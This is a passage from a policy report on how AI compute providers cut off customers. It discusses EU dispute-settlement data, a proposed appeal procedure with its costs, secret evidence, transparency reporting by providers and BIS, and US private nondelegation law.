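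The European Commission proposed repealing the P2B Regulation in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission reasoned that the Digital Services Act had made the regulation partly redundant. Göhsl (2026) argued in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators would first have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, because it borrows definitions from the regulation.

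Even the Commission wanted to keep Articles 4 and 11 until the end of 2032. In April 2026 the country chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, suggested amending the regulation instead of repealing it. Its compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), would keep the rules on contract terms and search rankings indefinitely and Articles 4 and 11 until the same date, but would delete the provisions on outside mediation. A business could still use the platform's own complaints desk, but would lose the independent mediation that follows it. A June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept the compromise and added a review every three years.

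The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Talks between the two cannot start until Parliament agrees one, so the regulation remains in force for now.

| | Chips rented for training | Public model-sharing site |
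| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons under the DSA | Only if the provider objects to the customer's information | Yes, for decisions about content |
| Internal complaint under the DSA | No | Yes, unless the company is small |
| Independent dispute body under the DSA | No | Yes, unless the company is small |
| Reasons and notice under the P2B Regulation | No | Only if businesses use it to sell to consumers |

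### How well the European appeals work

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified dispute bodies in eight EU countries. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells content moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's success. Another body, Appeals Centre Europe, published the largest set of recent figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). A trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board helped set up that centre with a grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*.

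| | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Eligibility | 12,400 eligible | 4,281 inadmissible |
| Decisions against the platform after a full review | 59% | 72.1% |
| Decisions made without the platform's evidence | 72% | 66% of content restriction cases that needed it |
| Average time | 65 days | Not given |
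| Compliance | No consistent data | Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta |

These bodies find a lot of mistakes, but people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 59% figure doesn't measure the share of all platform decisions that are wrong. Use of the system is also growing. The centre received 23 disputes on its first day in November 2024 and 128 on one day in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* (2026).

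Appeals against account suspensions are the most similar to appeals against a compute cut-off, and they work worst. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, because platforms did not send the content that had led to the suspension. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The centre disagreed with the platform in about a third of the cases it reviewed.

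Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the content. YouTube instead said it was holding back because the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share data.

When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favor by default, but the platform is free to ignore the decision. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

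The platforms' own complaint systems correct far more decisions. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that platforms reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions, or roughly 50 million. Many were probably quick corrections of automated mistakes. A compute provider could catch similar errors cheaply by having a second employee review each disputed cut-off before anyone needed an outside panel.

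### An appeal procedure for compute

People who want compute providers to enforce AI rules have generally written more about detecting violations than about correcting mistakes. In Heim and colleagues' diagram of the enforcer's role, the provider identifies a violation and takes "predefined actions", such as reporting the customer to a regulator or limiting its access. The diagram has no step for the customer to reply. The abstract of *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI-enabled influence and cyber operations, favors targeted suspensions proportionate to the danger and to the provider's control over it, but does not mention appeals.

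Nobody appears to have published a full appeal procedure for compute customers. The procedure below combines reasons and independent review from the DSA, reinstatement from the P2B Regulation, and short deadlines from emergency court orders. The time limits are untested suggestions.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional restriction | Provider | At once if waiting would be dangerous, otherwise after the human review |
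| Notice | Provider | The same day |
| Reasons | Provider | 2 days after the notice |
| Reply | Customer | Up to 7 days |
| Human review | An employee who did not make the first decision | 2 days |
| Independent appeal | Outside panel | 10 days |
| Restoration or compensation | Provider or government | 1 day to restore service; money can follow later |

**Provisional restriction.** The provider should restrict a customer before hearing its side only if waiting would be dangerous or unlawful. The provider could have asked about Alder's ownership in November, while the chips were still running under BIS's 90-day grace period. Whatever it restricts, the provider should keep the customer's data and saved models until the appeal is over.

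**Notice and reasons.** The notice can be two lines long and name someone to contact, but the reasons need more detail. Alder's provider, for example, would send the register entry naming the Shenzhen group, cite the BIS rule and ask for proof of the sale. A provider would also have to disclose any contact with officials about the customer, unless a court had ordered secrecy. Birch would then have written evidence of the call that preceded its suspension in case B.

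The person who reviews a customer's reply needs the authority to restore the account and enough knowledge to judge the dispute. Cedar, the protein-design startup in case C, needs a reviewer who can tell ordinary drug research from dangerous biology. A customer that replies on the day it gets the reasons could regain access to its chips within five days of the notice.

**Independent appeal.** The European results suggest that the panel needs to be able to demand the provider's file and make binding decisions, which the DSA bodies cannot do. If a provider withholds the file, fining it for each day of delay would be safer than automatically ruling for the customer. An automatic ruling is tolerable in a dispute over a deleted photograph, but here it could restore access to thousands of chips for a customer nobody has checked.

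Ten days is ambitious but not unrealistic. The American Arbitration Association, which handles disputes under many commercial contracts, can appoint an emergency arbitrator within one business day. BIS gives itself about three weeks to decide appeals against its temporary denial orders.

But a private panel could not exempt Alder from an export rule. It could decide whether the provider had handled Alder fairly, but BIS would have to decide whether the rule covered the company. BIS could do so within the same ten days and promise not to penalize a provider for relying on its decision in good faith. Without such a promise, a cautious provider might keep the chips off even after Alder won.

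A customer that wins its appeal should get back the same amount of compute, its files and any reserved time it lost. If the provider made the mistake, it should pay for work the customer has to repeat. If the Bureau of Industry and Security or another agency ordered the cut-off, the government should pay, although Congress would have to authorize that.

Compensation would also discourage over-enforcement, because a provider that dropped a customer by mistake would lose more than that customer's business. But a provider that feared a large payout might wait too long to stop a real attack. One solution is to protect it from liability for a short emergency restriction made in good faith, but hold it liable if it then ignores the customer's appeal.

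Providers could add most of this to their contracts now, but none of the three large cloud companies promises an internal appeal in its standard terms. Legislation would probably be necessary, so in the United States the requirements could face a First Amendment challenge. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 requiring large social media companies to explain their decisions to remove posts. Appeals courts disagreed about whether requiring individual explanations burdened the companies' speech too heavily, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) without settling the question. A compute provider would have a weaker objection, partly because it would have far fewer decisions to explain.

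### What a month without chips costs

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips at an illustrative price of $3 an hour each. The daily cost is:

10,000 × $3 × 24 = $720,000

At $720,000 a day, idle chips would cost $21.6 million over a 30-day appeal and $46.8 million over 65 days, the average at Appeals Centre Europe. The procedure above would take at most 22 days and cost about $15.8 million. A case that ended at human review with a same-day reply would cost $3.6 million.

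The contract determines who loses this money. A customer that has reserved the chips for a year may still owe the rent. One that pays by the hour stops paying, but its engineers can't train models and its product is delayed, which could cost it more than the rent. The provider might lease the chips to someone else during the appeal so they don't sit idle, but then it may have none to give back if the customer wins.

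At these prices, a panel that charged $50,000 and finished one day sooner would save more than 14 times its fee. But if Cedar, a small customer, rents 20 chips, a month without them represents only $43,200, less than the panel's fee. Small cases would need a cheaper process, probably a single reviewer working from documents, with the provider normally paying, as in Europe.

The provider can also reduce the cost by choosing a milder restriction. Developers regularly save a copy of a partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so they can resume training after a hardware failure. If the provider gives the customer an hour to save one, the customer loses almost no finished work. If it stops the chips without warning and the last checkpoint is three hours old, the customer has to repeat $90,000 of computing.

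The table compares three restrictions on the same customer. The cap leaves 2,000 of the 10,000 chips running, and the termination comes 60 days into a training run.

| Restriction | Idle chips over 30 days | Computing to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause at a saved checkpoint | $21.6 million | Almost none |
| Cap at 2,000 chips | $17.3 million | Almost none |
| Terminate and delete the files | $21.6 million | $43.2 million |

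A pause suits a dispute about an unfinished model, because the model cannot become more capable while the chips are off. If the customer is training a large model, a cap helps less than it seems to, because training would take about five times as long and the model might not fit on the remaining chips. A cap works much better for a company that mainly runs a finished model for paying users, because the company could keep serving its most important users until the appeal ends.

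Caps also suit rules that depend on the amount of compute. If Alder could keep the 750 or so chips that probably need no license, the restriction would idle $18,000 of compute a day instead of $72,000. But a cap does little to stop a customer from breaking into hospital networks, because that may take only a handful of chips.

Terminating a customer's service is hard to justify while an appeal is pending, because pausing the chips stops the same computing and leaves the files intact. Even a customer that loses its appeal should normally get back files that pose no danger, such as its accounting records.

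### Dangerous customers and secret evidence

In an emergency, the procedure lets the provider stop the chips before giving notice, because advance notice could help a dangerous customer move its work elsewhere. Once the chips have stopped, notice on the same day reveals little, since the customer can already see that something is wrong.

Investigators who want to watch a suspect without alerting it would probably want its account left open, because a cut-off would spoil the investigation with or without a notice. If they need the provider to stay silent, they can ask a judge to order it. Federal courts can already forbid a cloud company to tell a customer about a warrant for its data.

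Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency. Federal courts guard against this by limiting temporary restraining orders. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. The person it restrains can give two days' notice and ask the judge to lift it. A private party seeking one usually has to put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong.

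A compute provider's emergency restriction could likewise lapse after 14 days unless the independent panel confirmed it. For the customer with 10,000 chips, that would limit the loss from an unreviewed restriction to about $10 million of idle compute. But a missed deadline could put a dangerous customer back online. The panel should therefore hold a hearing automatically before the restriction lapses, and be able to extend it once, for a short period, if it gives written reasons.

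A provider can often explain a misuse case without teaching the customer how to avoid detection by describing what it found but not how. For example, it could tell a customer that their account had scanned thousands of hospital computers for weak passwords, without describing the software that detected the scanning.

Cedar's case is harder because if the provider named the exact protein sequence that triggered its automated check, someone with bad intentions could alter the sequence until the check no longer flagged it. Cedar might have to accept a summary, for example that the check had associated one project with a particular family of toxins. Cedar could then explain why it was studying them. The reviewer and the panel would see the full record.

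A lawyer with a security clearance could read the evidence, as the Ninth Circuit suggested in *Al Haramain*, when a summary of government secrets would leave out the detail that could expose a mistake. Britain began using such lawyers, called special advocates, in the late 1990s after the European Court of Human Rights criticized its use of secret evidence in deportation cases. They read the secret material, challenge it in a closed hearing and argue for disclosing more of it. After reading it, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person whose interests they represent without the court's permission.

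That restriction can make the advocate's job nearly impossible. An advocate who reads that the client attended a meeting in March cannot ask the client where they were that day. In 2009 the House of Lords held that terrorism suspects living under strict controls had to know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. Two years later the Supreme Court declined to require as much for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company in a commercial dispute might therefore be told less than the terrorism suspects were.

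Special advocates also worked on a case that closely resembles a compute restriction. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial companies to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear program. The Supreme Court struck down the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond first. The government had persuaded the court to read a secret judgment in a closed session. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, wrote afterwards that nothing in that judgment could have affected the result.

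An American version for compute would need lawyers with technical advisers, because few lawyers can judge a claim about a training run. The court that approves intelligence surveillance can already appoint security-cleared outside lawyers, although they advise the judges and do not represent the target. BIS could draw on a similar group and let the appeal panel, not the agency, choose the advocate for each case.

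If BIS had an informant's report that the Shenzhen group still appointed Alder's directors, the advocate could test the report and argue that Alder should be told the allegation but not the informant's name. Alder could then produce its board minutes in response.

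## What providers and governments should report publicly

A customer who wins an appeal can get its own cut-off corrected, but won't learn whether the same mistake affected anyone else. Suppose the ownership records that misled Alder Robotics' provider in case A are also out of date for 60 other companies. Each company would see only a private dispute about its own shareholders. If the provider published counts of its cut-offs by cause, somebody would probably notice the bad records quickly. Reporting could also expose government involvement. One suspension two days after an official's call, like Birch Lab's in case B, might be a coincidence, but 20 such suspensions in a year would be hard to explain as coincidence.

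Companies and agencies already publish many figures about requests, bans and licenses, but none of the reports described below counts the customers who lost compute because of an export rule or an official's call.

### Requests for data and requests to act

Cloud and AI companies mostly report how often governments ask them for information. Oracle's *Law Enforcement Requests* (2026), for example, covers subpoenas, search warrants and requests to preserve evidence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data from January to June 2026. OpenAI received 309 in the previous six months and disclosed data in about two-thirds of those cases, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*.

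An official's request that a company stop serving someone does not fit these categories. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved organizations at first, according to Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026), which relied on reporting by *The Intercept*. That was not a request for user data, so it did not belong among the 794.

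Apple reports legal requests for "actions by Apple" as well as for information. Compute providers could do the same, but they would also have to count informal requests, because an official who phones a provider's general counsel may never make a legal request.

### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes figures on the accounts it bans. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), earlier editions of that report, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). A campaign for people who lose AI accounts, No AI Lockout, has cited the figures for late 2025 as evidence of how common such losses are.

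| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

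Users won a much larger share of appeals in 2026. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate as their number grew nearly eightfold, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, and the totals fit either explanation. The totals also combine people who misused Claude with people who broke Anthropic's rules on where it offers its services, so they don't show how many lost access because of their location.

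OpenAI's page gives no total for banned accounts. Its European figures include a category for suspensions, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company also puts warnings in that category. The category therefore overstates how many people lost access.

These figures also cover access to finished models rather than rented chips. A startup that loses its Claude account may be able to switch to another company's model the same day, which is much easier than moving a half-trained model to another data center.

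### Why a reversal rate misleads

Suppose compute providers cut off 10,000 customers in a year, 500 of them appeal, and 250 win. Half of the appeals succeed, and the known errors make up 2.5% of all cut-offs (250 ÷ 10,000). Neither figure gives the overall error rate, because nobody has checked the 9,500 cases in which the customer did not appeal.

The reversal rate can also change when the quality of decisions stays the same. If providers began charging $5,000 for an appeal, customers with weak cases would stop appealing and the rate would probably rise.

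Missing outcomes also make reversal rates uncertain. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals*, published on a personal site, calculates that online platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of complaints from European users in the second half of 2025, counting only the 45.3 million complaints with disclosed outcomes. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. The combined rate would be about 28% if Google Search reversed none of those decisions and about 56% if it reversed them all.

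A random audit avoids most of these problems. An auditor could choose 400 of the 10,000 cut-offs at random, read the files and decide whether each one was justified. If 40 were mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, so providers wrongly cut off between 700 and 1,300 customers, and appeals helped 250 of them.

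The margin of error is much wider for small groups. If only 20 of the 400 files concern ownership and two of those 20 cut-offs were wrong, the estimated error rate is still 10%, but the margin is about 13 percentage points. An auditor who wanted to know about ownership disputes would have to draw a separate, larger sample of them.

Providers would also have to give the auditor the files. If 60 of the 400 are missing and the auditor finds 40 mistakes in the rest, the sample's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 25%. The suspension disputes at Appeals Centre Europe showed that missing evidence is a real danger.

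An audit should include some customers that the provider investigated and kept. Otherwise a provider could improve its score by ignoring real violations.

The EU already requires independent audits of the largest platforms, but these mainly test whether a platform obeys the DSA. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* found that 43% of the audit reports contained a negative opinion on the basic duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it.

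### Europe's database of reasons

The biggest public record of private enforcement is the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Whenever an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must send the database a copy of its statement of reasons, without personal data. In early September 2026 the Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms described 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

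The EU's database of statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act is a useful test of what happens when a regulator requires companies to explain their decisions on a standard form, though most of those decisions are nothing like a compute cut-off. According to Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of statements a month about product listings. Cloud companies that only rent out infrastructure do not have to submit statements.

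The most common reason given in the EU's Digital Services Act Transparency Database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which explains very little. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found similar vagueness in 131 million statements from November 2023. Platforms often chose broad categories and cited their terms without identifying the clause.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested whether the entries were complete. They collected all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the totals in the platforms' transparency reports, which the Commission had just standardized. The two should match because they describe the same decisions. The table gives some results for decisions that platforms took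 on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in its own report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some platforms also submitted decisions very late. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and then had a median delay of about 31 days. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. X described nearly all the decisions it submitted as fully manual, yet it made them on the day users posted the material, which Trujillo and his co-authors considered implausible.

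The study cannot establish which of two conflicting figures is right, because the platform supplied both. Some of the gaps may come from separate teams using different definitions. X got the lowest possible score for its database entries but tied for the highest score for its report. These scores depend partly on the researchers' judgment, but the gaps of millions between the figures do not.

The findings suggest that a compute database would need a better form. Facebook and Instagram filed more than 75% of their entries under the content type "other" and wrote in that the entries concerned accounts. Earlier researchers had complained that the form had no proper way to record action against an account, and nearly every compute cut-off would be an action of that kind. Trujillo and colleagues recommended making more fields compulsory and checking transparency reports automatically before publication.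 Both should be easier for compute, because providers would file far fewer entries and a person could complete each one.

### What hosting companies count

Under the DSA, hosting companies must publish annual reports even if they do not contribute to the database. AWS published its latest in February 2026 on its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* page (2026), and Microsoft's *Report Summaries* include one for Azure. The reports must cover action against illegal material and material that breaks the company's terms, so a company can comply without counting the customers it dropped because of who owns them.

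Worldstream's *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) is a good example of public reporting by a provider. The company runs data centers in the Netherlands and rents out servers. In 2025 it received 8,265 complaints about illegal material or activity, such as pirated films and network attacks, and took action 1,642 times. Governments sent it 175 orders for information and no orders to act against content. It did not suspend anyone for abuse on its own initiative.

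But Worldstream does not count file deletions separately from server shutdowns, so the 1,642 actions could include many shutdowns or very few. It had no usable figures on complaints from affected customers because it was not yet recording them systematically. It also checks who owns its customers and applies sanctions rules to them, but the report does not count how many it turned away as a result. A European company in Alder's position could lose its servers without changing any number in the report.

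The data from OVHcloud, a large French provider, have a similar gap because they cover notices and official orders but not removals. Kieran Maynard's *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)* counts nearly 3.3 million abuse reports in 2024, about 28% of them within the DSA's scope.

### What BIS publishes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes little about the effects of its licensing on a provider's customers. Its *FY2025 Annual Report* says that the agency "expeditiously" processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025. But a July 2026 letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) put the average processing time at 62 days, up from 38 in 2023, and cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

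An average based on finished applications leaves out those still waiting. This matters to Alder because its provider has only a 90-day grace period. If most applications take two months but one in ten takes a year, the average will look tolerable while some customers lose their chips before BIS decides their applications.

BIS could publish the number of data center applications, how long pending ones have waited and how many existing customers lost service meanwhile. Regular licensing statistics are feasible. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) accompanies quarterly figures that go back to 2008, and journalists and researchers use them to evaluate British policy.

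### The fields a compute report needs

The table lists what a provider should record for each cut-off, with possible entries for Birch. The provider would send the full record to a regulator and publish totals.

| Field | Possible entry for Birch | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Provider's terms, clause on risk; no public rule | Separates legal duties from the provider's own choices |
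| Could the provider lawfully have kept the customer? | Yes | Reveals over-enforcement |
| Official contact about the customer in the past 90 days | Commerce Department, two days earlier | Reveals possible pressure |
| Date the provider first considered a cut-off | The day after the call | Helps to show what caused the decision |
| Customer type | US nonprofit that develops AI | Reveals whether some groups lose access more often |
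| Compute lost and duration | Whole account, 30 days so far | Separates a brief pause from a ruined project |
| Notice and reasons | None beforehand; "risk review" | Tests whether the provider followed fair procedure |
| Appeal and outcome | Pending | Allows outsiders to calculate reversal rates |

If the form asked only whether an official had requested the cut-off, Birch's provider could truthfully answer no, because the official expressed a worry but never asked for a suspension. The provider would find it harder to avoid disclosing this if the form asked about any contact with officials.

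A field for the legal basis is not enough by itself either. Most providers' terms require customers to obey export law, so a provider could report Alder's case as a breach of its terms and leave out the BIS rule unless it had to name both, as it should. Having to say whether it could lawfully have kept the customer would also help the provider notice mistakes, such as cutting off all 1,000 of Alder's chips when about 750 probably needed no license.

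### Confidentiality and partial answers

The Export Control Reform Act generally forbids the government from releasing information from license applications unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that doing so is in the national interest. This restriction is reasonable because a published application could reveal a company's customers, prices and technical plans to its competitors.

The restriction on disclosing license information applies to the government, not to the applicant. In 2022, Nvidia told its investors about a government letter that required licenses for selling its best AI chips to China. A provider can likewise publish how many licenses it sought and how many customers it dropped while waiting for a decision, as long as its contracts with those customers allow it.

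Even totals can reveal a trade secret if they are small. If a provider reports that it closed one biology account in Texas, people in the industry may guess that it belonged to Cedar Bio, the startup in case C. The provider could report "fewer than ten" instead. It would also have to hide a second number, because otherwise a reader could find the missing figure by subtracting the other categories from the total.

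Gag orders also limit what companies can disclose. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* describes a common policy among technology companies of telling users about government requests for their data except where the law forbids it or in an emergency. For national security demands, US law lets companies publish ranges instead of exact numbers. Amazon's first report, in 2015, gave a range of zero to 249, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon has finally released its first transparency report*. A company may use narrower ranges of 100 if it reports once a year and waits another year before publishing. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld the government's refusal to let Twitter publish exact figures.

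Ranges and delays would suit some compute statistics, but a range that starts at zero would hide the most important fact about official pressure, whether there was any. Compute reports should list zero separately and start the first range at one. A delay of six months or a year would protect most investigations but would be too long for a customer that needed the information to sue. Gag orders mainly cover demands for information about customers, so they would not normally stop Birch's provider from disclosing a phone call about Birch's account.

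Legislators can receive details that are withheld from the public. In August 2025 President Trump signed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, which requires the Commerce Department to report to congressional committees every year on certain license applications. The report lists the applicant, recipient, item, value and decision, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025). The first report was due in August 2026. Congress.wiki's summary of the Senate version of the bill, *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act*, says that the details of individual cases are exempt from public disclosure but overall statistics are not.

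Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already ask for this information. The law requires BIS to provide it without being asked, which is useful because legislators cannot easily ask about a problem they have not noticed. However, the requirement covers only recipients that are both in a country under a US arms embargo and on one of two BIS lists, so it would not cover an application to keep Alder's chips running in Malaysia.

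Exporters also worry that the reports will leak. One person quoted by Export Compliance Daily pointed out that a lawsuit after a leak would come too late to save a company's reputation. An inspector general, a department's independent watchdog, could examine the same files with less risk of a leak because fewer people would see them, and could then publish an error rate without identifying any customer.

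### Would a log of official contacts help?

To help customers prove official pressure, Congress could require agencies to log every contact with a provider about an identifiable customer, including the date, the people involved, what the official wanted and whether anyone mentioned the provider's own dealings with the government. The Federal Communications Commission has a similar rule for many of its pending decisions. People who lobby its officials about one of these decisions must file a public summary of the contact, usually within two business days.

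Birch would learn whom to sue from the entry's existence alone, and might have enough evidence for a court to order the release of other documents.

The log would be much less reliable about what the official said, because an official who had just threatened a company would be unlikely to write that down. The provider should therefore keep its own log and complete it without seeing the official's version. If the official wrote "discussed security of open models" and the provider's lawyer wrote "asked about our licenses", the difference would give Birch something to investigate. But a provider that feared the department might write an equally bland entry.

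A log by itself also would not show that the call led to the suspension, as *Murthy* requires. The provider's record of when it first considered a cut-off would help establish whether it did. If the provider was considering one before the call, the two records together would help the official, so honest officials have good reason to want a log.

Many entries together might reveal a pattern that a single entry could not. Suppose officials mentioned 40 customers to providers in a year and 12 of them (30%) lost service within a month, compared with 1% of similar customers whom officials did not mention. That difference would deserve an investigation, but it would not prove coercion, since officials may have mentioned those customers precisely because they were dangerous.

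Some officials would try to avoid the log by dropping hints at conferences or sending messages through a trade association. Congress could discourage this by telling courts to presume that an unlogged contact was improper unless the agency had a good explanation. The rule would need an emergency exception so that an official who found hackers attacking a hospital could call first and log the contact afterwards. Investigators should also be able to seal an entry for a fixed period with a judge's approval.

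Publishing the whole log would be a mistake. If other providers could read that Commerce was worried about Birch, they might refuse to take it on, and one official's concern could become something like a blacklist. The public should get totals, the inspector general should see everything, and customers should receive the entries about themselves once they have been cut off. The Commerce Department could start logging its own calls without new legislation, much as the FDIC told its examiners to put recommendations about closing bank accounts in writing. Making providers keep the second log would probably take a statute, but without it the only record of a call would be the official's own.

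## How regulators can supervise private enforcers

Published figures can show that providers are cutting off customers who broke no rule, but a regulator still has to act on them. The private nondelegation doctrine, which bars government from giving a private body binding public power without keeping control of it, requires some supervision, but the minimum is low. An agency could meet it and still leave providers with a strong financial reason to drop lawful customers.

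### The legal minimum

The main cases began in the coal industry. In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives negotiate working hours and wages that would also bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). The justices objected that companies were regulating their competitors, whose interests might conflict with their own.

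Congress then changed the scheme so that boards of producers could propose minimum coal prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) showed that an agency may need little control over a private body that helps it regulate. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that helps make service affordable across the country. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those estimates to set what each company pays. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Supreme Court upheld the system 6–3 because, as SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research* puts it, the FCC relied on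 the nonprofit "only for non-binding advice". It was enough that the nonprofit's recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

If an industry group sent BIS a list of 500 customers to exclude from American compute, and an official signed it after a quick look, the arrangement might well satisfy this doctrine. The signature would still help the customers, who could bring a due process claim against the agency because an official had made the decision.

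Courts have been stricter when a private body's decision takes effect before any official reviews it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most brokers must belong to FINRA to deal with the public. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, of continuing to overcharge customers after an order to stop, and began a fast-track case that could have ended in the firm's expulsion.

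In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from enforcing any expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force the firm to close its trading business, which a later win at the SEC could not undo. The ruling was preliminary and did not limit FINRA's other powers.

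In 2020 Congress authorized a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national horse-racing rules on doping and track safety. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2022 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little control over the rules. Congress responded by letting the FTC change them. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's history of the litigation, notes that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

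Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Authority can investigate a trainer, impose a fine and go to court without asking the FTC. The trainer can appeal to an administrative law judge and then perhaps to the FTC, but the penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that this was unconstitutional and that *Consumers' Research* did not change its view. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had upheld the system in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement".

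The Sixth Circuit thought it mattered that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before acting. The Fifth Circuit did not think an unused power to intervene was enough. Oklahoma and other states petitioned the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The federal government has also asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which the Fifth Circuit has put on hold. The petitions were still pending in early September.

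### What role does a compute provider have?

| Private body's role | Example | Who makes the binding decision | Equivalent for compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives advice | The nonprofit in *Consumers' Research* | The agency | A provider sends BIS ownership records, and BIS decides |
| Applies a public rule to its own business | An employer checks whether a new hire may legally work | The agency sets the test, and the company decides whom it will deal with | Alder's provider ends the service |
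| Makes the final decision for others | FINRA expels a brokerage | The private body, unless an agency reviews it first | An industry body bans a customer from every data center |

A private nondelegation claim would probably fail in case A, where Alder Robotics' provider applied a rule that BIS had written. Alder could argue that the provider had the final say in practice, because nobody at BIS reviews a cut-off. But the provider can end the service under its contract anyway, and its decision does not legally stop another company from renting chips to Alder.

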